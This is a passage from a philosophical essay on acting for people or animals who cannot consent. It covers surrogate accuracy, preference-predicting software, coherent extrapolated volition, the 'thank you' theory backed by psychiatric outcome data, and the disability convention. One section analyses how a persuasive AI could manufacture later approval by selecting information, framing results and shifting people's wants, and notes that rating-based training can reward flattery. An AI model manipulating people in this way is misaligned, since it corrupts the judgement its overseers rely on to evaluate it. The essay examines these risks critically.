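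Later research has found similar results. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a 2024 review, found a median agreement of 71%, with individual results from 33% to 100%. In *I Wish I Knew*, Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 667 Swiss adults over fifty with those of their partners. Between 35% and 81% gave the right answer, depending on the question, while more than 80% thought they knew their partner's wishes rather well or very well. The lowest scores are partly due to the format, since many questions required an exact match on a four-point scale.

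Even the higher scores can mislead. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* tested 200 pairs on imaginary strokes. When the choice was between a clot-dissolving drug and no treatment, surrogates predicted 96% of the answers correctly. But 195 of the 200 patients wanted the drug, and the surrogates identified only one of the five who did not. Statisticians correct for this with a measure called kappa:

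kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Since almost everyone said yes, chance alone would produce about 95% agreement, so kappa is only 0.18, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Kappa was −0.02 for the question of whether the patient would join a certain kind of drug trial.

The Swiss figures show the same problem. About 95% of the participants would refuse life-prolonging treatment if they were unlikely to regain capacity, and 81% of respondents predicted their partner's answer correctly. They would have been right more often if they had all guessed "refuse", although about half of those who did not predict correctly said they had no idea. Surrogates do worst when a patient wants something unusual, which is when someone like the Christian Scientist most needs them to be right.

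One likely reason is that people assume their partners are like themselves. Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2019), in *On the Likelihood of Surrogates Conforming to the Substituted Judgment Standard*, asked 153 people in relationships to make imaginary end-of-life decisions and to predict their partner's. Their predictions were similar to their own choices. In real decisions, many surrogates may not be trying to predict what the patient would choose. A study cited in *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate’s decision-making is inadequate* found that 78% of surrogates focused more on the patient's well-being than on the patient's preferences.

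### Software that predicts preferences

A computer might predict what patients would want better than surrogates do. Shalowitz and colleagues tried a simple rule based on American opinion surveys. It predicts that a patient wants life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1% chance of recovering the ability to reason, remember and communicate, and otherwise predicts refusal. In the scenarios where they could compare the two, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and surrogates 78.4%, even though the rule used no information about the individual patient. Annette Rid and David Wendler developed the idea into a formal proposal in 2014, according to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*. They wanted large surveys linking treatment preferences to characteristics such as age, religion and education.

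Critics object that such a program would treat people as members of groups. Shalowitz and colleagues invent an example in which 90% of highly educated Native American men over fifty would refuse antibiotics for pneumonia if they had advanced Alzheimer's disease. They consider such a figure strong evidence about what a particular man in that group would want. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* presents the opposing view that a decision should rest on factors reflecting the patient's own values.

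*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) addresses this objection by proposing to train a language model on an individual's writing and records. The proposal drew more than a dozen published responses. Two critics, Georg Starke and Ralf Jox, doubted that a language model could grasp the personal reasoning behind a patient's preferences. They then helped build a working predictor using other machine-learning methods.

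*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) reports how well three models predicted whether each of 1,811 Swiss survey participants would want resuscitation if their heart or breathing stopped. One model used demographic data, another used information likely to be in medical records, and the third used richer data about the person's preferences. All three were more accurate than the participants' partners, with an accuracy of up to 70.6%. This is less impressive than it sounds, because 63.3% of the sample that Meier and colleagues drew from the same survey wanted resuscitation, so a program that always answered yes would have been right about that often.

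Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) reply to their critics in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*. They argue that a family can respect a grandfather's wish to refuse treatment in a coma without knowing exactly why he holds it. This fits Enoch's point that a doctor may need to know only that a patient would agree. They also suggest that a program could cite evidence for people to assess, such as an old email in which the patient said he would never want to live without being able to communicate. They have not yet completed and tested their own prototype.

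Such a program is hard to test because the patient cannot confirm its prediction while incapacitated, and may die if doctors withhold treatment. A patient who recovers may have been changed by the illness. Earp and colleagues accept that no method can avoid these problems, and propose comparing predictors with surrogates on imaginary cases, as researchers already do.

In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 experienced surrogates supported using software that predicts patients' preferences, but participants generally wanted surrogates to decide how much weight to give it. The other five said they would not use it because they based their decisions on the patient's best interests.

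Better software would make substituted judgement more accurate, which would help doctors avoid treatment that conflicts with a patient's deep commitments. But it would not give them the patient's consent, because even a program that was never wrong would only predict what the patient would have decided.

### Patients with no past to consult

A surrogate for a fifty-year-old can draw on decades of that person's conversations and choices, but the parents of a baby have almost nothing of this kind. They can imagine the adult their daughter will become, but that adult's values don't exist yet and will depend partly on how they raise her. A deaf child who receives a cochlear implant might grow up glad to have it, while the same child, raised without one in a signing community, might grow up glad not to have one. Her parents can ask what she would want if she understood, but they still won't know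 which of these adults to consult.

The test is still of some limited use with a cat. Suppose the cat has a painful abscess, and draining it will bring relief within hours. The cat already wants the pain to stop, so the vet can leave its desires as they are and imagine only that it knows the procedure will bring relief. This is fairly similar to telling the man about the damaged bridge.

The tumour is a different case, because to agree to two bad weeks in return for six more months, the cat would need some idea of the future and some view about how much suffering a longer life is worth. An animal with those thoughts would probably want things that no cat wants, so the vet could learn very little about the actual patient from that animal's consent.

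Enoch's defence of hypothetical consent doesn't help here either, since it relies on commitments the patient already has. A baby has none yet, and a cat probably never will. If the vet says the cat would agree because the operation is good for it, the justification rests entirely on the benefit. The objection Enoch answered for the unconscious woman then succeeds, and the vet still has to decide what is best for the cat.

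In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer extends the problem to beings far more intelligent than humans. He imagines humans whose purpose is to do what ants want, and presents their lives through invented memoirs. The narrator of the seventh is a spaceship engineer who accelerates some ants to nearly the speed of light, so that time passes more slowly for them and they can watch other colonies develop at high speed. The Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences has decided that the ants would probably want this.

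The Council gave up asking the ants long ago because they cannot understand the question. It now interprets their behaviour and the little they can communicate, but its members disagree about how. The engineer may submit his own theory, but he hasn't had time to read all the existing ones.

Nobody on the Council is careless or cruel, and the engineer knows of no better arrangement, but Conitzer doubts that it is meaningful to ask what the ants would want if they could comprehend space travel, because ants that could comprehend it would have to be different from actual ants. The Council could instead maximise the ants' pleasure minus their pain. Conitzer points out that this would reflect the Council's view of what is good for ants more than anything the ants want.

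The story doesn't prove that humans would be in the ants' position. Conitzer considers the possibility that a superintelligent AI would be only somewhat ahead of humans, who could then still contribute to decisions if given enough time and help. He finds it hard to see why anyone would be confident that the gap would be that small.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the risks of AI, made a proposal much like the Council's. He suggested that a superintelligent AI should work out what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. The AI would act on these wishes only where they agree, which is what "coherent" means in the title.

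In Yudkowsky's first example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. A helper who knows this serves Fred better by giving him box B. The helper corrects one false belief, and Fred's aim stays the same. The full proposal involves much larger changes, and Yudkowsky names three ways in which they can go wrong or become hard to follow. The AI may be unable to predict what a person would come to want (spread), the person's wishes may conflict with each other (muddle), and the result may be hard to explain to the person as they are now (distance). If the distance were great enough, people would live with decisions made in their name that they could not understand.

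One objection is that human wishes may never converge. A devout believer and a committed atheist might disagree even more after learning more and thinking longer. Yudkowsky answers that the AI should hold back where people disagree, and that disagreement should block an action more easily than agreement authorises one. This protects people from having one group's values imposed on them, but the AI might then do very little, even when its help would save lives.

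Critics also object that the designers have to choose the conditions. Someone who meets the same arguments in a different order may reach different conclusions, and "the people we wished we were" depends on which of a person's wishes the AI starts from. Yudkowsky replies that the AI should extrapolate people as they would want to be extrapolated, but the designers must still choose how to find that out. Gerald Dworkin faced the same problem with the word "rational", and an AI's greater intelligence does not solve it.

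People also disagree about whose wishes count. Yudkowsky's proposal starts from living humans and leaves out animals. He can reply that the AI would protect animals if better-informed humans would care about them. The cat's protection would then depend on human goodwill, much as it now depends on its owner's goodwill.

The comparison with the ants suggests a further objection, that a person who had learned and thought for the equivalent of a thousand years might be as different from anyone alive as a cat that understood tumours would be from an ordinary cat. Defenders can reasonably answer, at least for small changes, that humans, unlike ants, already have views about how they would like to change. They go to school, seek advice and try to give up habits they dislike, and they usually regard the person who results as themselves. This answer is weaker for larger changes, because fewer of the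 person's present commitments would remain to guide the extrapolation.

Yudkowsky meant the procedure to leave humanity in charge of its own future, and he allowed that people's extrapolated wishes might replace the procedure with something else. He later wrote that it was unsuitable as a goal for the first advanced AI and should be used only when an AI's designers were already very confident that they could align it. These qualifications reduce the risk of a bad extrapolation, but they do not resolve the concern about sovereignty, because even a correct extrapolation would only predict what people would choose, without their having chosen it.

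## The view that later approval can justify an intervention

Some writers have argued that a person's later approval, or good reason to expect it, is what entitles others to act on them when they cannot consent. If the man in psychosis recovers, someone can ask him whether the staff were right to give him the injection. His answer will be his own judgement rather than a prediction of it.

In the 1970s the American psychiatrist Alan Stone described a well-known version of this view as the "thank you theory" of paternalistic intervention. Under this theory, a psychiatrist may override a refusal only if the patient lacks the capacity to refuse and the treatment is likely to help. The patient is then expected to be thankful once capacity returns, but the intervention can meet both conditions even if the patient never expresses thanks.

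Gerald Dworkin gave later approval a larger role in his original essay on paternalism, though only for children. He called a parent's restrictions "a wager by the parent on the child's subsequent recognition" of their wisdom. Carter (1977), in *Justifying Paternalism*, built a general theory on the idea, starting from a person's right to non-interference, which that person can waive by consenting. *Paternalism and Subsequent Consent* (Van De Veer, 1979) quotes her main condition, which is that the person must explicitly consent beforehand, explicitly consent afterwards, or be disposed to consent afterwards when someone asks or supplies a relevant piece of information. The Japanese speaker on the damaged bridge therefore need not explicitly consent, as long as he would agree once somebody explained the danger in Japanese.

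### Can consent come afterwards?

Van De Veer objects that people keep a right until they give it up. If the man had a right on Monday not to be injected, it is hard to see how anything he says in June could remove it. Gunderson (2008), in *Genetic Engineering and the Consent of Future Persons*, repeats an example from Tziporah Kasachkoff. If someone steals your property and you later approve, your approval does not turn the theft into a loan. Gunderson adds that a right against treatment without consent would protect patients very little if doctors could treat first and then wait to see whether the patient waived it. He thinks later agreement is closer to forgiveness or approval than to consent.

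Chwang (2009), in *A Defense of Subsequent Consent*, replies that critics confuse consent with gratitude. He argues that consent, whether given before or after, is not minding, in the sense of giving up any claim to compensation. Suppose a prankster throws your bag into a river, and neither of you knows that a poisonous scorpion has just crawled into it. You may be glad he did it and still demand that he pay for the bag. In another case, a graduate student cited a draft of Chwang's paper and asked permission afterwards. Chwang had no wish for the citation but didn't mind it, so by his account he consented.

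Critics also point out that the person may die before consenting. In Van De Veer's example, lightning kills the person, so whether the intervention was moral would depend on chance. Chwang answers that chance can also affect ordinary consent, because someone might trick a surgeon into believing that a patient had agreed. If we judge people by what they could reasonably expect, the surgeon did nothing wrong, and neither did the rescuer whose beneficiary died too soon.

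This reply is fair, but it gives up much of what made later approval attractive. Chwang accepts that if reasonable expectation is what counts, the authority to act comes from the expectation, not the consent. The psychiatrist is then acting on a prediction, as a surrogate does, and Enoch's worry about who has the final say applies again.

Chwang also considers a man who has sex with women against their will because he expects them to approve afterwards. Chwang agrees that this is rape, because in something so intimate, a refusal at the time outweighs consent given at another time. But holding someone down and injecting him is also a serious intrusion on his body. The expected approval could be the same in both cases, so if the injection is permissible and the sex is not, the difference must lie in the patient's incapacity and need for treatment.

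The Victorian Web's *Weak Paternalism* gives later verdicts a smaller role that is easier to defend. If the man on the bridge condemns his rescuer, the rescue was still justified, as long as the rescuer could not have known he would object. But his condemnation rules out stopping him again. Likewise, a patient who condemns an injection after recovering gives the staff strong evidence about how to treat him in the next episode, and he may be able to put his wishes in writing beforehand.

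### What patients say after they recover

Shah and Basu (2010) report in *Coercion in psychiatric care* that many providers believe patients end up grateful for coercion. Owen and colleagues (2009) tested this at the Maudsley Hospital in London. Earlier researchers had recorded whether patients changed their minds, but not whether they had capacity when they did.

The Maudsley team interviewed 200 patients from 350 consecutive admissions to three wards. They found that 115 lacked the capacity to make the main treatment decision, which was usually whether to take medication or to be in hospital. They saw 94 of these patients again at discharge or after a month, whichever came sooner. They assessed capacity again before asking, "do you think the right decisions were taken on your behalf?"

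By then 35 patients had regained capacity, and 29 of them said yes. Another 59 had not regained it. Of these, 49 gave an answer and 20 said yes. The approval rate depends heavily on whom one counts:

| Patients counted | Approved | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those who regained capacity | 29 | 35 | 83% |
| Those who did not, but answered | 20 | 49 | 41% |
| Everyone who answered | 49 | 84 | 58% |
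| All 115, if every missing answer is a no | 49 | 115 | 43% |
| All 115, if every missing answer is a yes | 80 | 115 | 70% |

The 83% is impressive because it comes from people who could again reason about their treatment, including many whom the hospital had detained. Of the 21 detained patients who regained capacity, 17 agreed that the doctors' decisions had been right for them, although four wished the doctors had not made some of those decisions. Because the figure comes from only 35 people, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 66% to 93%.

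However, a psychiatrist deciding whether to inject someone does not know whether that patient will recover. Of the 94 patients the team saw again, 29 (31%) both regained capacity and approved. More may have done so later, but a psychiatrist who expected each patient to regain capacity and approve within a month would have been wrong about most of them.

The test of capacity may also raise the approval rate among those who pass it. Someone who still insists he was never ill may fail the test, and he is also likely to think the doctors were wrong. Some of the people who disapprove could therefore be counted as lacking capacity. The researchers assessed capacity before asking for opinions, so the answers did not sway their assessments, but this could not remove the overlap.

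A much larger European study found lower approval. McLaughlin, Giacco and Priebe (2016), in *Use of Coercive Measures during Involuntary Psychiatric Admission and Treatment Outcomes*, analysed data on 2,030 detained patients in ten countries. After three months, interviewers asked them to rate their admission from 0 (entirely wrong) to 10 (entirely right). Of the 1,353 who took part, 847 (62.6%) gave a rating above the midpoint of 5. The views of the patients whom the interviewers did not reach are unknown. If they all disapproved, approval across the full sample would be 42%. Many eligible patients had also declined to join the study.

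Among patients who had received medication by force or under strong pressure from several staff, 57.7% approved of their admission, compared with 64.6% of the others. The difference remained after McLaughlin and colleagues adjusted for country and the severity of symptoms at admission. They found no such link for seclusion or physical restraint. The difference can't prove that forced medication caused the disapproval, because staff may use it more on patients who already object most strongly. But the lower approval is still a problem for the thank you theory, because these were the patients whose treatment most needed justifying.

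In a British study led by Stefan Priebe, only 40% of patients thought a year later that their involuntary admission had been justified. The European study used different patients, so comparing the two does not establish that approval fades once people leave hospital. The British researchers also did not record which patients had capacity when they answered.

According to Shah and Basu, a 2006 review by Christina Katsakou and Priebe found that between 33% and 81% of patients, depending on the study, later regarded their admission as justified or their treatment as beneficial. Part of that range may come from combining two different opinions, since a patient can believe that a drug helped him and still think that nobody had the right to force it on him.

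### What a yes leaves out

Patients often approve of one part of an intervention and object to another. *Experiences with legally mandated treatment in patients with schizophrenia* (Plahouras, Mehta and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 18 interview-based studies with a total of 401 patients. Patients in 12 of the studies recognised some benefit. One, whom staff had persuaded to have electroconvulsive therapy, said it had "benefited me enormously". Patients in 12 studies complained of lost freedom, and patients in ten complained that staff had told them too little.

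In another study, Katsakou and colleagues found that patients with mixed feelings believed they had needed urgent treatment and that hospital had prevented further harm, but also thought that care in the community or a shorter voluntary stay might have been enough. A yes or no answer about the admission hides this distinction, which matters because staff may be entitled to treat someone but not to use more force than the treatment requires.

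Patients may also say yes for reasons unrelated to their opinion. Owen and colleagues worried that some would do so in the hope of going home sooner. They told patients that the researchers were independent of the ward and that the answers would not affect their care, but a detained patient might not believe this. In the European study, 152 of those interviewed were still in hospital. Other patients may say no because, after fighting the staff for weeks, they find it hard to admit that the staff were right.

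### Adults looking back on childhood

Doctors often justify forced treatment of young people with anorexia by pointing to their later gratitude. A starving teenager may pull out her feeding tube, and staff may restrain her to put it back. *Ethical issues related to restrictive practices for anorexia nervosa in young people* (Yan, Yeo and colleagues, 2026) reviews 40 papers on such treatment. Several argue that young people often come to appreciate the treatment during recovery, especially if they have good relationships with their carers and clinicians.

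There is little evidence that patients later approve. The review covers 40 papers from a search that ended in May 2023, and only three are empirical. None of those three is among the 13 papers for which it lists retrospective gratitude as a key ethical theme. Clinicians who write that patients thank them may be reporting honestly, but they hear mostly from patients who survived and stayed in touch. Yan and colleagues also note that gratitude is not usually accepted in medicine as a reason for paternalism, although some writers treat anorexia as an exception.

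Many people who had surgery as intersex infants later condemned what doctors had done. From the 1950s, surgeons in many countries operated on babies whose genitals did not look typically male or female. Many of these operations addressed no threat to physical health. Doctors and parents expected the child to be happier with a typical-looking body, so they were making much the same wager Dworkin describes.

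Surgeons removed the clitoris of one such child, Cheryl Chase, when she was eighteen months old, and she learned of it from her medical records as an adult. In 1993 she founded the Intersex Society of North America, which campaigned to delay such surgery until patients could decide for themselves. Its members described scarring, loss of sexual sensation and years of secrecy. In 2015 Malta banned such surgery on children when it can wait until the child is able to consent. Some adults who had early surgery are content with it, and campaigners are not a random sample of patients. But their testimony shows that well-meaning adults can be badly wrong about what a child will come to accept.

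The secrecy raises a further problem for Carter's theory, because a woman cannot approve or condemn an operation she doesn't know about. Carter's condition covers this by asking what she would say if she learned the facts, but a doctor who hides the records prevents anyone from finding out.

Adults' memories can also mislead them. The philosopher Peter Gardner, whom Chwang quotes, points out that people may look back through "rose-tinted spectacles" or dismiss a child's suffering, even their own, as unimportant. Chwang replies that people who consent in advance can be just as unrealistic about what lies ahead. That is true, but a patient who consents in advance can usually withdraw her consent if she changes her mind, while an adult who changes her mind about surgery she had in infancy cannot undo it.

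### Approval that the intervention creates

Treatment can also cause the approval that is supposed to justify it. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, imagines a drug that leads people to make terrible choices but makes them happy with those choices and glad they took the drug. Even if they knew this beforehand, their future gladness would be no reason to take it.

The obvious answer is to discount later approval that comes from distorted judgement. Chwang argues that the opinion a person held before being brainwashed should count for more than the one held afterwards, and that consent is worthless if someone produced it by bypassing the person's reason. But antipsychotic medication also changes a patient's mind, and in this case psychiatrists trust the later opinion. They can defend this by pointing to abilities that anyone can check and that brainwashing would not give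 the patient. The recovered patient can follow evidence about the hospital, answer objections and still disagree with his doctors about other things.

Children are a harder case because they often have no earlier opinion to compare with their later approval. Chwang mentions religious cults that restrict their children and teach them values that will lead them to approve of the restrictions later. Ordinary parents do something similar when they teach a child to value education and make her go to school. Chwang thinks some of these influences are legitimate and others are not, but he leaves open how to tell them apart.

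Harman argues, more surprisingly, that later approval can be reasonable and still fail to justify the choice. Her example is whether to give a deaf baby a cochlear implant. Whichever way the parents decide, they will love the adult their child becomes and be glad they did not raise someone with a very different personality. The same prediction supports both choices, so the parents can't use it to decide between them.

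Harman explains the problem by pointing out that the parents come to love the adult their child becomes. This attachment makes it reasonable for them to prefer the past that produced this person, but they do not yet have it when they decide. Harman thinks that hearing is better for the child, which is controversial, but her point about attachment doesn't depend on it. The same reasoning applies to the adult who looks back. The philosopher R. Jay Wallace, in a passage quoted by Bioethics Today's *The Impossibility of Regret*, argues that people can consistently be glad of their own disability and choose that their children not have it.

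The argument is weaker in the case of the man in psychosis. A few weeks of medication are unlikely to give him a new character that he becomes attached to, and he would probably not have been just as glad if the staff had left him untreated. The argument is strongest for interventions that shape a whole life, but those are also the ones that people take longest to approve or disapprove of.

The cat will never approve or disapprove of its treatment in hindsight, and neither will a person who never gains or regains capacity, or a baby who dies after failed surgery. If later approval were necessary, nobody could be entitled to treat any of them. Later approval could at most be one of several possible grounds for treatment, and the vet needs a different one to treat the cat.

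### An AI that influences its judges

An advanced AI system might defend an intervention on people by pointing out that they approved of it afterwards. This would be worth something only if people were less likely to approve of bad interventions than of good ones. Suppose, to invent some figures, that people later approve of 90% of good interventions and 30% of bad ones. If an intervention seemed equally likely to be good or bad, then learning that people approved should raise the chance that it was good to 75%:

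P(good | approval) = (0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.75

Now suppose the AI is persuasive enough to win approval for 90% of bad interventions as well. The chance that the intervention was good stays at 50%, so the approval is no evidence that it was.

The AI might have this effect without brainwashing anyone, by choosing which results people see, explaining them in the most favourable way, or gradually changing what people want. This could happen even if nobody designed the AI to manipulate people. Developers already train language models partly on people's ratings of their answers, which can reward flattery as well as real help.

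Psychiatrists influence their patients too, but a recovered patient can consult another doctor, read about the drug and talk to friends who saw him when he was ill. If an AI acted for reasons that no human could follow, people would have much less to check its account against.

Chwang's rule about brainwashing suggests giving more weight to opinions people held before the AI could influence them, or to the opinions of people it has not reached. This would help when the AI's effects are easy to describe in advance. It would help less with consequences nobody could have foreseen. Also, people who had grown up with the AI, like the children of the cult, would have no earlier opinion to consult.

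## The view that refusal and distress set limits

The cat will never approve of its operation, but it can struggle when the vet picks it up. Some people think this struggle matters morally. They hold that a patient who cannot understand the reasons for a treatment can still refuse it, and that the refusal limits what others may do.

In the strongest version, the patient can veto the treatment by refusing it, without having to show that the doctor's reasons are bad. In weaker versions, refusal counts against the treatment, so the doctor needs a better justification or a gentler method.

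Holly Kantin and David Wendler, in *Is There a Role for Assent or Dissent in Animal Research?* (2015), distinguish two reasons for taking a refusal seriously. One is welfare, since a patient who refuses is often in pain or afraid, and force usually makes this worse. The other is agency, since a being that can make its own choices may have a claim to have them respected, even if ignoring them would cause no suffering. Someone who thinks benefit is enough to justify treatment can accept the welfare reason by counting distress as one of the treatment's harms. The agency reason is a bigger challenge to that view, because it can apply even when the treatment would do more good than harm.

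### The disability convention

The strongest version of this view has support in international law. In 2006 the United Nations adopted the Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities. Article 12 gives disabled people the same legal capacity as everyone else, in every area of life. The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which monitors the convention, interpreted the article in *General comment No. 1* (2014).

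Legal capacity is the ability to hold rights and to exercise them, for example by signing a contract or refusing an operation. Most legal systems let someone else decide for a person who fails a test of decision-making capacity. The Committee holds that everyone has legal capacity because they are human, and that poor decision-making skills are no reason to remove it. It objects that authorities discriminate against disabled people when applying capacity tests, and that the tests assume an assessor can accurately judge how another person's mind works.

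The Committee therefore wants states to replace surrogates with supporters. A disabled woman might choose a friend or an advocate to help her decide, ask for simpler information, or use someone who understands her unusual way of communicating. She can dismiss a supporter at any time, and the supporter must follow her will and preferences, not her best interests. If nobody can work out what she wants after significant efforts, those supporting her should act on the "best interpretation" of her will and preferences.

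The Committee also tells states to abolish laws that allow forced psychiatric treatment. Under that rule, hospital staff could explain the drug to the man in psychosis, bring in a friend he trusts and offer him other kinds of help, but they could not inject him while he refused.

The Committee does not give children the same power. Their best interests remain "a primary consideration", and disabled children's wishes should receive the same respect as other children's. The Committee's argument is about equality between disabled and non-disabled people, so it gives little support for respecting a three-year-old's refusal of an injection, and none for respecting a cat's.

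In *Mental health disabilities and human rights protections*, Szmukler and Bach (2015) explain why existing law looks discriminatory. In most rich countries, a heart patient with capacity may refuse life-saving treatment. But a psychiatric patient can lose this right if she has a mental disorder and is at risk, even if she has capacity. The law also allows the state to detain people with mental disorders because they might hurt someone, while other equally dangerous people stay free until they commit an offence. In England, patients with serious mental illness commit about 1.5% of serious violent offences.

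This is a strong objection to many mental health laws, but it doesn't show that incapacity should never matter. A legislature could drop the requirement for a diagnosis and apply one test of capacity to everybody, including people confused by a head injury or an infection. George Szmukler and John Dawson have proposed a law of this kind, and Northern Ireland passed one in 2016.

### The psychiatrists' reply

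Appelbaum (2016), in *Protecting the Rights of Persons With Disabilities*, points out that on the Committee's reading, doctors would have to respect a delirious woman's refusal of antibiotics for pneumonia, even if she died of an infection they could have treated, and that relatives could not stop a man in a manic episode from spending his life savings. The World Psychiatric Association's *WPA Position Statement on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities* (2017) adds the example of severely depressed people who intend to kill themselves because their illness has made them hopeless.

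The Committee insists that disabled people have the same right as others to take risks and make mistakes. This answer is reasonable when a supporter has time to talk to someone about their money, but much less convincing for the woman with delirium, who may not realise she is taking a risk and could die before anyone can make her understand.

Appelbaum also rejects the charge of discrimination. A delusion about a treatment is relevant to whether someone can decide about that treatment, whereas an employer who discriminates by turning down a capable worker because of race is relying on something that has nothing to do with the job. Some critics think the Committee has misread the convention. Appelbaum is less sure, because organisations of former psychiatric patients helped to draft it and probably intended the Committee's reading.

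In 2019 Appelbaum advised governments to ignore the convention where it conflicts with common sense. ENUSP (2019), a European network of people who have used or survived psychiatric services, replied in an open letter that this was a call to ignore international law and rights that disabled people had fought hard to win.

The Committee's position may also block plans that patients have made for themselves. *Psychiatric Advance Directives* (Scholten, Gieselmann and colleagues, 2019) describes an invented patient, Daniel, a 23-year-old with schizophrenia. He has stopped taking his medication and has been banging his head against a wall. When a psychiatrist recommends restarting the medication, he shouts that she wants to poison him. His sister then produces a directive he wrote after his last hospital stay. In it, he rules out older antipsychotics such as haloperidol, which gave him unpleasant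 side effects, and explains that low doses of drugs such as olanzapine help him most.

On the Committee's reading, Daniel's current refusal cancels his directive. Scholten and colleagues would give the directive priority if he still lacked capacity after receiving support. The psychiatrist could then rely on his earlier preference for olanzapine, but could not give him haloperidol. Scholten and colleagues report that none of the 402 directives analysed in studies from the United States, Britain and India refused all psychiatric treatment. Patients seem to use them mainly to choose between treatments.

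Many patients want their earlier instructions to prevail. In *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, a British survey, 411 of the 463 people who endorsed such directives mentioned that illness distorts their thinking. This figure covers only people who favour the directives, so it doesn't show how many patients would object. The Committee allows people to specify in a directive when it should take effect, but Scholten and colleagues doubt that this solves the problem, because the Committee would still have to explain why a clear refusal during the crisis does not revoke the directive.

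Governments have not settled the dispute. Ireland told the Committee in August that it would keep its reservation to the convention, according to The Irish Times' *Ireland will retain substitute decision-making for disabled people when ‘necessary’, UN told* (2026). The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (2026) took the other side when it voted unanimously to oppose a draft treaty on involuntary psychiatric treatment, citing a possible conflict with the convention (Heuwing, *A Vote Against Making Things Worse*, 2026). The draft would regulate coercion, but opponents fear it would also make coercion look acceptable. Thirteen organisations repeated their opposition in July in Mental Health Europe's *Council of Europe must not legitimise coercion in psychiatry* (2026).

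### Which wish is the person's own?

A compromise is to follow the person's will but to allow that a present refusal may not express it. Szmukler and Bach would first ask what the person's will and preferences are, and then whether the present decision fits them. If it conflicts with values the person has long held, others might be entitled to intervene to protect those values, but only if the person was suffering significant harm and every attempt at support had failed. A medical emergency might not leave time for all these steps.

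*Supported Decision Making in the Prevention of Compulsory Interventions* discusses severely depressed patients who wanted to stay alive and well before their illness but now want to leave hospital and end their lives. The clinician should begin by explaining that most people recover from depression and that treatment is available. A patient who refuses to stay in hospital might agree to have a crisis team treat her at home, and then nobody would have to decide whether her earlier or current wishes should prevail.

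If she refuses that too, the compromise allows the doctor to act on her earlier commitment to living. This is close to substituted judgement, though it gives more attention to her present wishes. Szmukler and Bach suggest that it may not be deciding for someone else, since the aim is to carry out the patient's own will. The Committee would probably disagree. It originally listed three features of substitute decision-making, joined by "and", so an arrangement that followed the person's own will might not have met the definition. In its *General comment No. 1 (2014), Corrigendum* (2018), the Committee changed "and" to "or". Removing someone's legal capacity for a single decision now counts as substitute decision-making, even if the decision reflects what that person has always wanted.

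Donnelly (2016), in *Best Interests in the Mental Capacity Act*, also wants the law to give more weight to will and preferences but denies that states can or should abolish all substitute decision-making. This seems right for the woman with delirium. The compromise respects what she cares about, while under the Committee's position she could die because of a few days of confusion.

This approach is less helpful when nobody knows the person's lasting commitments. Szmukler and Bach mention someone with a severe lifelong disability who has spent years in an institution and has no close friends or relatives to interpret her wishes. They also ask whether a person who has been psychotic for many years might have acquired a new identity whose values deserve respect. If so, a doctor who insists on the person's old values could be imposing the wishes of someone who, in a sense, no longer exists.

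### When a child says no

A baby has no lasting commitments to weigh against its crying, so doctors need another way to decide how much a young child's refusal should count. Under the American Academy of Pediatrics' recommendations for seeking a child's assent, the doctor helps the child understand her condition as well as someone her age can and tells her what to expect. The doctor then checks what she has understood and whether anyone is pressuring her, and asks if she is willing to go ahead. For a blood test, a seven-year-old might need to know that a needle will go into her arm, that it will hurt briefly, and that the doctor wants to find out why she is ill. Unlike an adult giving consent, she does not need to compare the risks of different treatments.

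Children have more power to refuse in research. American federal rules define assent as a child's affirmative agreement, so failing to object is not enough. If a study offers no direct benefit to a child who is able to assent, researchers generally cannot enrol her unless she agrees. A review board can waive the assent requirement if a study offers an important health benefit that the child could not get elsewhere.

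In a 2006 paper, Wendler argued that most children cannot understand research well enough to give assent until they are about fourteen. But he thought researchers should respect sustained dissent from younger children, because doing so is meant to protect them from harm. A four-year-old who keeps pulling her arm away is showing that the study distresses her, whether or not she understands what a study is.

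Doctors rarely treat a child's refusal as binding when the child needs treatment. A girl with meningitis who refuses antibiotics may die, whereas a healthy girl loses nothing by refusing to give blood for a study that would cause her pain for other people's benefit. It therefore makes sense to give a refusal more weight when it does the child little harm and the procedure would mainly have benefited others.

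The *Gillick* case allows a mature child to accept treatment, but she cannot always refuse it. In 1992 the English Court of Appeal allowed doctors to treat a sixteen-year-old with anorexia against her wishes, and held that courts could override a refusal by a minor who had capacity.

Anorexia is an especially difficult case because patients may reason well about most things while the illness distorts how they think about food. Yan and colleagues cite a review in which 13% to 44% of anorexia admissions, depending on the study, involved involuntary treatment. Critics in the papers they reviewed warn that forced tube feeding can make patients resist more and damage their relationships with parents and clinicians. Others argue that compulsion can be a relief, because patients may feel less guilty about taking in food if someone else decides for them.

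A child's refusal can affect how doctors treat her even when it cannot stop the treatment. The Academy has advised doctors not to ask for a child's view unless they intend to take it seriously, and to tell her if the treatment will happen anyway. A nurse giving an injection can also numb the skin, let the child choose which arm to use, or wait ten minutes while she calms down. If the injection can wait until next week, there is little reason to hold her down today.

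### When an animal says no

Kantin and Wendler make a similar argument about animals in research. Most experiments do not benefit the animal, so its welfare gives researchers a reason to consider its dissent, and sometimes to stop. This applies to every species used. For chimpanzees at least, Kantin and Wendler think agency is another reason to consider dissent, and that researchers should seek the animals' assent when possible.

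A pet at the vet's is more like a sick child, because it may benefit from the procedure it resists. Hiestand observes that vets usually respond to dissent with restraint, sedation, training or food, and she compares this to holding children still for vaccinations. In her view, animals and children can clearly refuse, and the disagreement is about whether anyone has a duty to respect their refusal. Some philosophers who believe chimpanzees can act autonomously still deny that this alone creates such a duty.

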